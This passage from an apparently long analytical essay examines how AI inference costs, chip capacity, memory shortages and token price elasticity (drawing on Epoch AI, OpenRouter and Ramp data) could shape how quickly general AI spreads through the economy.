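A new architecture could instead get more out of each token. The agent from the first section, which reads about 5 million tokens over a hundred turns, would read only 100,000 if it could learn from each part in a single reading. Repeated text is already billed at a discount, so the agent's input bill would fall only about sixfold. An architecture that also needed much less written reasoning to reach good answers would save more.

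*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, mentions two other candidate architectures. Diffusion language models produce many tokens in parallel, and recurrent networks take the same time for each token however long the text is. Producing tokens in parallel would probably help a busy provider less than its speed suggests, because it uses the same idle capacity as large batches. Looped transformers, which send a token through the same layers several times, save memory but not arithmetic. *Does the Mixer Matter?* cites a finding that they close only 34 to 50 per cent of the gap between a small model and a larger one that does the same amount of arithmetic.

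A sharp fall in price would not by itself show that a revolution had happened, because new abilities already tend to get cheaper very quickly, perhaps partly because rivals catch up. A better test would measure the chip time per completed task, on the same chips and at the same quality, using work that developers had not trained for. Chip time measured this way probably falls to about a third each year, though the trend is uncertain. A tenfold gain within a year would be well above that trend, and a hundredfold gain would deliver about four years of progress at once.

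By this standard, V4.1-Flash is a good year's progress but not a revolution, since it needs a third as much arithmetic as V4-Pro to generate text and a sixth as much to process its input. If a developer claims a revolutionary gain and releases the model's parameters, outsiders could check the claim within weeks by running the model on their own chips.

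## Hardware gains and the number of AI workers that the world's chips could run

Unlike a software gain, a better chip doesn't help until factories have made it in large numbers. Engineers usually spend years designing it. A manufacturer such as TSMC then makes the processor, a memory company supplies the stacks of fast memory that sit beside it, and a packaging plant joins the two. The buyer also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling. Even after the new chip goes on sale, most AI computing happens on older chips for a while.

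### How quickly a better chip raises total capacity

Let *K* be the compute stock, meaning the total capacity of the AI chips installed today. Let *A* be the capacity that factories add in a year and *d* the share of the stock that owners retire. The stock a year later is

(1 − *d*)*K* + *A*

Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the 8-bit computing capacity of all AI chips sold so far rose 2.6-fold in a year. Chips sold in that year therefore make up about 60 per cent of that capacity, so *A* is about 0.6 if today's stock is 1.

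Suppose that a new chip does ten times as much as the old one and costs the same to make. Factories switch a fifth of their output to it in the first year, three fifths in the second and all of it in the third. Owners retire 10 per cent of their chips each year. In the table, "steady output" means that factories keep making as many chips as last year. "Growing output" means that additions to computing capacity would rise 2.5-fold a year even without the new chip. They have risen at that rate since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

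| End of year | Steady output, new chip | Growing output, old chips | Growing output, new chip | Gain from the new chip when output grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 2.1-fold |
| 2 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 29 | 4.8-fold |
| 3 | 11.5 | 14.7 | 119 | 8.1-fold |
| 4 | 16.4 | 37 | 342 | 9.3-fold |

With steady output, the new chip raises total capacity tenfold during the third year. Retiring 20 per cent of the stock each year instead of 10 hardly changes this. But if output keeps growing at its recent rate, capacity also rises tenfold by the third year without any breakthrough. The last column shows the gain from the breakthrough alone, which is still slightly less than tenfold after four years. A tenfold software gain that worked on every chip would raise capacity by the full tenfold as soon as providers installed it.

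Much of the recent growth in capacity comes from rising spending, which may not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware investment grew about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. If spending stopped growing and chip performance per dollar rose about 1.5-fold a year, capacity would take until the fifth year to rise tenfold.

A new generation of chips can take over quickly, as Nvidia's Blackwell did. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips and 4 million of the older Hopper chips, according to a company disclosure that Epoch AI uses to check its own estimates. By the middle of 2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for running AI agents, according to a Russian news report based on Epoch AI's data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

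### Computation per dollar and per watt

Computation per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Computation per watt in leading AI supercomputers has risen about 34 per cent a year. At these rates, computation per dollar takes almost six years to rise tenfold, and computation per watt takes almost eight.

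Counting arithmetic alone can understate progress, because running an agent also depends on memory and on the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced an index that includes both. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a context of 262,000 stored tokens and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, the world's capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year that its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold, and Nvidia's GB300 chip can serve eight times as many requests at once as the older H200.

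However, the index is a calculation of what the hardware could do. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the calculated output. The jump from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to improve on the GB300 by about 2.2 times.

NVIDIA advertises a bigger gain, of up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt for the GB300 as for the H200. An eightfold gain per chip is only about fourfold per watt, because a GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H200. But the two figures are based on different workloads. NVIDIA's comes from a test designed by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which requests average about 27,000 tokens and the system must respond at a set speed. An older system that barely reaches that speed can serve very few users, which makes the newer one look much better. The test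 is independent, but NVIDIA chose which results to advertise.

### Proposals for much better chips

Conventional chips use energy and time to move data between memory and the arithmetic circuits, and several companies hope to avoid most of that movement.

One approach is to build chips only for inference. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of very fast memory on the chip. In 2025, the independent firm Artificial Analysis measured more than 2,500 tokens a second for a single user of the model Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras hardware, against about 1,000 on Nvidia's Blackwell. It did not measure cost in that test, and a large model needs many wafers. Independent tests have found that chips from Cerebras, SambaNova and Intel's Gaudi line draw 10 to 60 per cent more power when idle than Nvidia's and AMD's do, so their owners have to keep them busy. The start-up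 Etched went further and designed a chip that runs only transformers. In 2024, before delivering any to customers, it claimed that a server with eight of these chips would produce 500,000 tokens a second from a model with 70 billion parameters.

A chip can also have a single model built into its circuits. Taalas said in February 2026 that its first such chip produced about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, cost a twentieth as much to build as conventional hardware and used a tenth of the power. These are the company's own figures, and they apply to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Taalas also rounded the parameters so heavily that quality suffered. More seriously, the model can't be replaced. If the cost of a given ability keeps falling thirteenfold a year, largely because of better models, a twentyfold cost advantage lasts only about 14 months. Taalas says it can build a new model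 into a chip in two months, but customers would have to buy new chips each time.

Chips that **compute inside memory** store each parameter as the electrical resistance of a memory cell. Applying the input as a voltage multiplies it by the parameter, and the currents from many cells add up along a shared wire, so the parameters never have to move. IBM researchers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that such a chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt. They ran a speech model with 45 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses for each token. Analogue circuits are also imprecise, and a large model may tolerate the errors less well.

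Processors can also multiply numbers using light, by passing it through components that weaken it by a set amount. The company Lightmatter reported in 2025 that its optical processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100, a conventional chip that was already on sale, is rated at about 1.4 trillion per watt. The optical processor was less efficient partly because converting signals between electricity and light takes energy.

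All four approaches might improve efficiency by a large factor in some uses. Only the inference chips have independent results on large models, and those results measure speed.

### How far conventional chips can improve

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is more than 200 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, though each operation erases many bits. Conventional chips can't get close to that minimum because they have to charge and discharge wires, which takes energy in proportion to the wire's length and the square of the voltage. If engineers lower the voltage too far, the transistors leak current and make errors.

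Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that these effects would limit conventional chips to about 200 times their efficiency at the time. If efficiency grew by 34 per cent a year, chips would take 18 years to reach that limit. It is therefore unlikely to slow the spread of general AI soon, although designers may find each further improvement harder.

Better energy efficiency would lower the price of AI only a little. According to Stanford figures in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, the world had AI chips equivalent to 17.1 million H100s in early 2026, and AI data centres used 29.6 gigawatts of power, or about 1.7 kilowatts per H100. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each H100 costs 26 cents an hour, compared with about $2 to rent the chip. But where electricity is scarce, more efficient chips allow more AI to run on the same supply.

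### Counting AI workers

The number of AI workers that the world's chips could run is

*N* = *Ku*/*c*

where *K* is the compute stock, *u* the share of its rated capacity that actually goes into their work, and *c* the computation that one worker needs. An AI worker here means one copy of a model, running without a break.

By May 2026, the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, *K* is 2 × 10²² operations a second. Heffernan expects inference to use about two thirds of AI computing in 2026. If chips run inference at 15 per cent of their rated speed, which is only an assumption, *u* is two thirds of 0.15, or 0.1.

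A model with 50 billion active parameters, about as many as V4-Pro, needs 10¹¹ operations per token, at two operations per active parameter. If it processes 100,000 tokens an hour, or 28 a second, *c* is 2.8 × 10¹² operations a second and *N* is about 720 million. The next table shows how much *N* changes with the assumptions.

| Tokens processed per hour | 5 billion active parameters | 50 billion | 500 billion |
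|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 72 billion workers | 7.2 billion | 720 million |
| 100,000 | 7.2 billion | 720 million | 72 million |
| 1 million | 720 million | 72 million | 7.2 million |
| 10 million | 72 million | 7.2 million | 720,000 |

The top row is roughly the rate at which a person speaks. A model that writes 100 tokens a second without pausing produces 360,000 an hour. GPT-6 Astra processed 39.4 million tokens per task in the three-hour agent benchmark described earlier, which is at least 13 million an hour.

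Much of that is repeated text, however, which needs little new computation. Such text makes up more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. At one consultancy, it made up 96 per cent of the input. If the same share of Astra's tokens were repeated, only about 500,000 an hour would need the full computation.

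The number of agents can also be estimated from memory, since their stored text takes up space. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 million of them have 1.6 billion gigabytes. Suppose half of this holds the agents' stored contexts, of 262,000 tokens each. In the format of DeepSeek's first model, each context would take 102 gigabytes, so fewer than 8 million agents would fit. In the format of V4.1-Flash, each would take 0.23 gigabytes, so 3.4 billion would fit. A software change can therefore change the number of workers more than several generations of chips would. Neither figure is a forecast, because the chips might reach the limit of their computing power before they run out of memory.

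### Epoch AI's estimate

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from memory because its supply limits AI chip production. They estimate how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast kind stacked beside the processor, manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. They convert this into a number of GB300 chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

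Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the world's chips could run 33 to 171 million agents if they all used today's most capable models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If the agents used V4-Pro instead, the same chips could run 1.9 billion of them, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people. The choice of model alone therefore changes the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 58.

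The estimate assumes that all these chips run agents day and night. But developers also need chips for training and research, and Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could keep some of the hardware offline. Their revenue estimate assumes that only 20 per cent of the computing power serves paying customers. At current prices, that would still bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing this by the hours worked gives a price of $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on how the revenue and hours ranges are paired. Li and Bye calculate that AI developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year, so they consider a glut of agents possible.

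An hour of an agent's work is also not equivalent to an hour of an employee's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the organization tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own real work in November 2026, and that none met its standard for an employee. The count therefore shows how many copies the hardware could run, not whether they could replace employees.

### Memory, factories and power

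An earlier forecast of the compute stock has held up fairly well. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projected growth from 10 to 100 million H100-equivalents in about three years. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from 20 million in May 2026, it will reach nearly 90 million by the end of 2027. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports a faster rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023.

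Memory is the clearest obstacle to continuing at this pace. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor manufacturing. Manufacturers could in principle have made more AI processors by making fewer for phones, but other customers used little HBM or packaging capacity that could be diverted to AI chips.

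The memory shortage will probably continue. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites an estimate that supply will meet only about 60 per cent of HBM demand by the end of 2027. Most new factories will not open until 2027 or 2028, and the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is a leading supplier, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Memory companies benefit from high prices, so their forecasts deserve some caution, but buyers also want more memory in each chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra to carry a terabyte, nearly 13 times as much as an H100. A chip that stores the model in its own circuits, like Taalas's, would avoid HBM but need far more silicon for a large model.

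Output can still rise quickly. The total computing power of the TPU chips that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more chips, and each was on average about a fifth more powerful, so most of the increase came from the larger number of chips.

Electricity supply has to grow as well. If new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year while energy efficiency improves by 34 per cent, each year's new chips need almost twice as much power as the previous year's. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the United States will be able to supply it. He expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest chip patterns.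 A chip that was ten times as fast but used the same energy per operation would shift the constraint back to electricity, because it would need ten times as much power to run at full speed.

### Whether cost or quantity would bind first

A single employer is limited first by cost, since it can rent a few chips even during a worldwide shortage. But the economy as a whole could run out of chips long before most work had passed the adoption threshold.

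The employer in the earlier examples can pay up to $48 for the compute that replaces an hour of work, enough to rent 24 H100s at $2 an hour each. If each copy of a general system needed that many, it would barely be worth using, and the two thirds of today's chip stock that serves inference could run only about 560,000 copies, enough to do 2.3 million full-time jobs. To match the hours of 100 million knowledge workers, each copy would have to run on about half an H100, costing $1.10 an hour. If a copy cost between $1.10 and $48 an hour, AI would be cheap enough to use for more jobs than the chips could handle.

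Employers would then compete for the chips, and the price of compute would rise until some employers stopped bidding. There are already signs of this. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

If only one developer had a general system, the shortage would be worse. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 2.3 million H100s for the quarter. Even if Anthropic stopped training new models, those chips could run at most about 95,000 copies that need 24 each. To rent more, it would have to outbid other buyers.

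Going from 2.3 million jobs to 100 million requires a 43-fold increase, which would take about four years with the stock growing 2.5-fold a year. It would take less than two years if software also cut the computation needed for each job by two-thirds every year. A 43-fold breakthrough in software could close the gap at once, but a hardware breakthrough of the same size could not.

If general systems need little computation from the start, cost and chip supply would do little to slow their spread. A system that needs no more computation than V4-Pro would be cheap, and the chips shipped through 2027 could run more copies of it than there are knowledge workers to replace. Its spread would instead depend on how well it worked and how quickly people could check the results.

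## How buyers and developers respond when AI gets cheaper

Suppose a developer has 100 chips, 60 serving customers and 40 training new models, and its engineers find a way to serve customers with half the computation. The developer could serve twice as many customers on the same 60 chips. It could also serve its current customers with 30 chips and train with the other 70, or give those customers a model twice as large at the old price. Of these options, only the first puts AI into wider use immediately.

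Buyers have a similar choice. A law firm whose AI bill halves can give AI more work, switch to a better model or keep the savings.

### Wider access or better models

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget. One of their examples is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93 per cent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

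Suppose that training a model with a new ability costs $100 million today and that the cost falls by a factor of three each year. A company with $10 million to spend could train one in about two years, and a research group with $100,000 could do so in just over six. By then, $100 million would buy the equivalent of a thousand times as much training as it does now, and the leading developer would probably have moved on to other abilities. An ability can therefore spread widely while large developers stay ahead of small ones.

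Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that each developer's budget stays constant, that efficiency gains reach everyone equally, and that developers use only the AI models they train themselves. They acknowledge that the largest developers have raised their spending and may keep some discoveries secret, which would widen the gap between them and other developers.

Employers mostly rent models that someone else has trained, so the access effect reaches them through the price of inference. It can also reach them much sooner, because a firm that can't afford to train a model may still be able to pay for a single task. The performance effect also applies, since employers can use the same budget to buy longer reasoning, more attempts or a larger model. But they pay again for every task, so the spread of AI depends on how many tasks are worth the price.

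How buyers use a saving depends on how much they value better performance. Pilz and colleagues describe a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds almost nothing. An application that recognises a fixed set of voice commands, for example, gains little from a larger vocabulary. But in a lawsuit or automated trading, a slight advantage over the opponent can be worth a lot, so buyers may spend the whole saving on a better model.

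Eric Glyman, co-chief executive of the corporate card company Ramp, thinks much office work has already reached such a ceiling. In Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), he suggests that a model with an IQ of 120 might be enough for accounting. Ramp's data give him some support. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* calls businesses' adoption of Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 "mediocre", and Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) reports that the most capable models' share of token use fell from about 53 per cent in early August 2026 to 45 per cent in September. But Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that those models' share of spending rose slightly in October, from 67.7 to 69.5 per cent, so many buyers evidently still want the best models for some of their work.

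### Jevons's argument about coal

In his 1865 book *The Coal Question*, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain would burn more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. An engine that burns half as much coal for the same work makes power cheaper, and people find new uses for cheap power. If they use more than twice as much power, they burn more coal than before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

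When the price of AI falls, total spending on it rises only if price elasticity, *ε* (epsilon), is above one. Price elasticity is the percentage rise in use that goes with a 1 per cent fall in price. Because spending is price times use, a 1 per cent fall in price changes spending by about *ε* − 1 per cent.

For larger changes, let *γ* be efficiency, as in the adoption rule, and suppose that compute keeps its price and makes up the whole cost of a task. A gain of *γ* then divides the cost of each task by *γ*, and the number of tasks grows in proportion to *γ*^*ε*. Each task needs only 1/*γ* as much compute, so total compute and total spending are both proportional to

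*γ*^*ε*/*γ* = *γ*^(*ε* − 1)

The table shows what happens after a tenfold gain.

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total compute and spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | falls to a third |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | 1.6 times as much |
| 2 | 100 times as many | 10 times as much |

AI does more work in every row, including those where spending falls or stays the same. In November 2026, Glyman said that "over the last two months, Jevons paradox broke", meaning that cheaper tokens had stopped bringing in more spending. That is bad for companies that sell tokens, but AI could still be spreading quickly. With an elasticity of one, a tenfold gain in efficiency would lead to ten times as much work without increasing revenue.

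Jevons was writing about coal, which corresponds to compute in AI. People also use his paradox to explain why token use has risen, but tokens are closer to the power that a steam engine delivers, and their use would grow as they got cheaper at any price elasticity of demand above zero.

Human review makes demand respond less to the price of compute. In the first section's example, a task needs $30 of compute and $12 of review, so a 1 per cent fall in the price of compute lowers the full cost by 0.71 per cent. After a tenfold efficiency gain, compute costs $3 of a total of $15, and the same fall lowers the full cost by 0.2 per cent. If the number of tasks rises by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in full cost, a 1 per cent fall in the price of compute raises the number of tasks by 1.4 per cent before the gain and 0.4 per cent after it. Spending on AI would then rise with the first efficiency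 gains and fall with later ones, even though buyers' sensitivity to full cost had not changed.

Elasticity also depends on how long buyers have had to adjust, because a firm that saves money by using AI may need years to expand. In simulations by Esposito and Zhang, a sudden efficiency gain immediately cuts firms' labour hours by 4.6 per cent, since firms automate existing work before they can grow. The same gain spread over seven years cuts hours by only about 0.25 per cent. A weak response in the first few months after a price cut therefore doesn't reliably predict the eventual one.

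### What OpenRouter's customers did

The richest public data come from the AI marketplace OpenRouter. Peter Walker, its head of insights, reports in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* that OpenRouter processed about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion in late September 2026. The average price per million tokens fell from 77 cents to 14 cents. Multiplying tokens by price implies that weekly spending rose about 60-fold, from about $385,000 to $23 million.

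Between the start of 2026 and late November, token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold and spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83 per cent. *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, takes these OpenRouter figures from MarketWatch. The elasticity calculated from them fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 in the fourth quarter so far. Over the whole period, measured in logarithms, it is about 2.2.

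The figure of 5.5 is a ratio between two changes that happened at the same time, not a measure of how much price affects use. Use was also growing for other reasons, such as better models and the arrival of agents. If price alone explained the figure, a tenfold price cut would increase use more than 300,000-fold. The ratio also becomes very large when the price hardly moves. According to the data company YipitData, the average price on OpenRouter fell by only about 15 per cent in the first three months of 2026. If use triples during a 15 per cent price fall, the ratio is 6.8, even if the lower price has no effect on use.

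The same problem can make the measured ratio greater than one when the true elasticity is less than one. Suppose use would have doubled in three months anyway, and a 40 per cent price cut raises it by a further 25 per cent, to 2.5 times the starting level. The measured ratio is 1.8, which suggests that price cuts increase spending. The true elasticity is about 0.4, so the price cut reduced spending below what it would have been.

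For the same reason, the drop from 5.5 to 1.2 does not necessarily mean that buyers have become less sensitive to price. Growth from other causes may have slowed, or prices may have started falling faster. OpenRouter's explanation is that demand for compute remains strong and buyers have learned to use it more efficiently.

The average price also changes when customers change what they buy. Agents reread a lot of text, and providers charge less for repeated input. Suppose ordinary input costs $1 per million tokens and repeated input costs 10 cents. If the repeated share of input rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the average price falls from 55 cents to 19 cents, even though no provider has changed its prices. Agents overtook people as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter in February 2026, so they probably raised token use and lowered the average price at the same time.

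OpenAI discounted GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from 27 July to 14 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold. Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed at its list price, rose only 1.1-fold, so a general surge in demand can't explain much of the increase. Nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model kept using it.

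However, most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other developers. Suppose Luna had 1 per cent of all tokens before the discount and its use rose 13.8-fold. If 12 of the 12.8 extra points came from rival models, total AI use would have risen by only 0.8 per cent. Customers respond far more to the price of one model than to the price of AI in general, because switching to a similar model is easy.

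In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the commentator whoisnnamdi estimates from OpenRouter data that the price elasticity of demand for tokens is almost exactly one. Within a given model, price explains only 18 per cent of the variation in token use.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Anthropic earned $13.1 billion from metered use in the first half of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). That is about $500 million a week, more than twenty times what OpenRouter's customers spent on all models in September. YipitData describes those customers as likely to be price-sensitive and often looking for the best deal per token. Open-weight models account for about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and 26 per cent of its spending, whereas only 3.6 per cent of the businesses on Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. If a company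 moves existing work to OpenRouter from elsewhere, that also counts as growth.

Figures for the whole market have other faults. Fortune compares a fall of more than 90 per cent in token prices since 2023 with a doubling of spending. But according to the Los Angeles Times article *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026), the doubling began only in 2025. Because the two changes cover different periods, they can't be used to calculate an elasticity.

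### Cheaper tokens from more expensive chips

In 2026, token prices fell while the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, rose. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. It concludes that AI costs more to provide than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is growing.

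The two prices alone don't establish this, because the chip time needed per token can change. Erdil's estimate of 52 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B, at a chip rent of $2 an hour, implies about 15 minutes of chip time. If the rent rose to $3 but better software cut the chip time by two thirds, a million tokens would cost providers 26 cents. They could then halve their prices and keep the same profit margin.

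Better software can even raise rents. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, all of them are busy serving customers, and a software gain lets them produce ten times as many tokens. Sellers have to lower the price until buyers take all the extra tokens. At an elasticity of *ε*, the price per token falls by a factor of 10^(1/*ε*), while each hour of chip time produces ten times as many tokens.

| Elasticity | Fall in token price | Earnings from an hour of chip time |
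|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100-fold | a tenth as much |
| 1 | 10-fold | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 6.8-fold | 1.5 times as much |
| 2 | 3.2-fold | 3.2 times as much |

If elasticity is above one, chip owners earn more from every hour and can charge more rent. Under Jevons's argument, tokens should therefore get cheaper and chips more expensive when the supply of compute can't grow quickly. Seeing both doesn't prove the argument, though, because developers also rent chips for training, and the memory shortage makes new chips harder to get.

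With chips in short supply, buyers also don't get the whole gain through lower prices. At a demand elasticity of two, a tenfold improvement makes tokens only 3.2 times cheaper, and chip owners keep the rest. In the model by Esposito and Zhang, a higher price for compute brings more of it onto the market. If supply grew in proportion to that price, the same improvement would make tokens 4.6 times cheaper. Tokens would become ten times cheaper only if chips were available without limit at the old rent.

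While chips are scarce, prices can stay above the cost of owning and running them. Suppose that cost is $1.20 an hour and buyers will pay $3 an hour for the last chip available. An owner with no spare chips gains nothing by charging less, because it can't serve any more customers. Normally, the high price would attract new supply until the extra profit disappeared, but new memory factories take years to build. According to the Los Angeles Times, buyers had already taken all the top GPUs and high-bandwidth memory available through 2026.

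Sellers may also reserve scarce chips for the customers who pay most. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz notes that the output price of Google's leading model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million tokens over four generations, and that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 5. A general AI system that appeared during a shortage could therefore stay expensive even if it needed little computation.

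Some measures of token prices partly reflect what people choose to buy. Silicon Data's index of token spending nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then fell by almost a fifth by early July. The index combines prices with usage, so it can fall because customers move to cheaper models. The company describes it as an approximate measure of how much buyers are willing to pay.

### What businesses pay

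Ramp sees the payments of more than 70,000 American businesses. Roytburg, citing Ramp's September data, reports that these businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents in September, a fall of 41 per cent. OpenAI's customers paid 48 cents and Anthropic's paid 90 cents.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thinks the fall came partly from price cuts and partly from customers choosing cheaper models. As a rough illustration, if the most capable models cost $2 per million tokens and the others 30 cents, the drop in the top models' share from 53 to 45 per cent would lower the average price by 11 per cent without any price cut. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, large customers also negotiate discounts, and their contracts rarely commit them to spending more than usual.

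Spending on tokens rose by 42 per cent in July but by only 1.5 per cent across August and September, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. In October, Ramp recorded a 1.65 per cent rise in AI spending and a 21 per cent fall in the average token price. If both figures cover the same purchases, token use rose by about 29 per cent, and the ratio of the log changes in use and price is about 1.07 in size. This ratio has the same weaknesses as OpenRouter's, but the two are notably close given that Ramp's customers are a different group.

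One possible reason is that many firms have fixed budgets. A firm that spends the same amount every month buys twice as many tokens when the price halves, so its elasticity is one. Uber is now in roughly this position, having used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and introduced a $1,500 monthly cap in June. Northwood Systems' *AI Token Economics* reports that the cap applies to each coding tool an employee uses, so someone with two tools can spend $3,000. Before the cap, Uber used internal leaderboards to celebrate heavy use.

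If budgets explain the flat spending, spending could rise again when managers set new ones. Glyman thinks flat budgets are a mistake, since a firm that makes $10,000 from $1,000 of tokens should buy more. He concedes that the slowdown may be temporary. Between 23 September and 23 October, token spending on Ramp rose 8.9 per cent.

The amounts differ enormously between firms. The table gives Ramp's figures for October and how many hours of human work the same money would buy at $60 an hour.

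| Businesses on Ramp | AI spending per employee per month | Equivalent human work |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | $10,200 | 170 hours |
| Top 10 per cent | $801 | 13 hours |
| Median firm | $16.32 | 16 minutes |

A firm in the top 1 per cent spends about as much on AI per employee as on an employee's wages, so a tenfold price cut would matter a lot. The same cut would save the median firm less than $15 per employee each month, so current prices are very unlikely to be what keeps it from trying more AI, though an agent that works for days might still be too expensive.

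The top 1 per cent also account for about 80 per cent of the money that businesses on Ramp spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. If they cut their spending by 10 per cent, everyone else would have to spend 40 per cent more to make up the difference. Kharazian told the journalist Derek Thompson that the average business was spending 13 times as much on tokens as in January 2025, but a few very large customers could account for most of that rise, so the average may not reflect what most firms do.

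Payments may be more concentrated than use, because some of the largest customers resell AI inside their own products. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) reports that two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and suggests that they were probably the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If so, thousands of firms that use one of these tools would appear in the data as a single customer.

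### Patterns that would favour each view

The three views of how general AI will spread imply different combinations of price, use and spending.

| View | Cost of the same completed task | Work given to AI | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breakthrough makes AI cheap quickly | falls tenfold or more within a year, on existing chips | jumps in many occupations at once | could rise or fall, depending on elasticity |
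| AI spreads gradually as costs fall | falls steadily | grows occupation by occupation, often starting where pay is high | spreads from a few heavy users to ordinary firms |
| Price is not the main obstacle | may fall at any speed | hardly responds until firms reorganise or rules change | falls roughly in line with the price |

Total spending is the least useful measure. It could fall because people ran out of work to give AI after a breakthrough, or because firms never changed how they work. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know how many tasks AI completes and in which occupations. Token counts can't replace task counts, since an inefficient agent uses more tokens to do the same job.

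Ramp's new figures by department are one sign that AI spending is spreading gradually. In October, engineering teams made 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but the share from customer service and support had grown to 13.3 per cent, from 0.8 per cent in June. Support work usually pays less than engineering, so falling costs should open up these occupations in roughly this order. Support teams can also often use cheap, fast models. But Ramp has only just begun to publish these figures, and a few large firms could account for much of the change.

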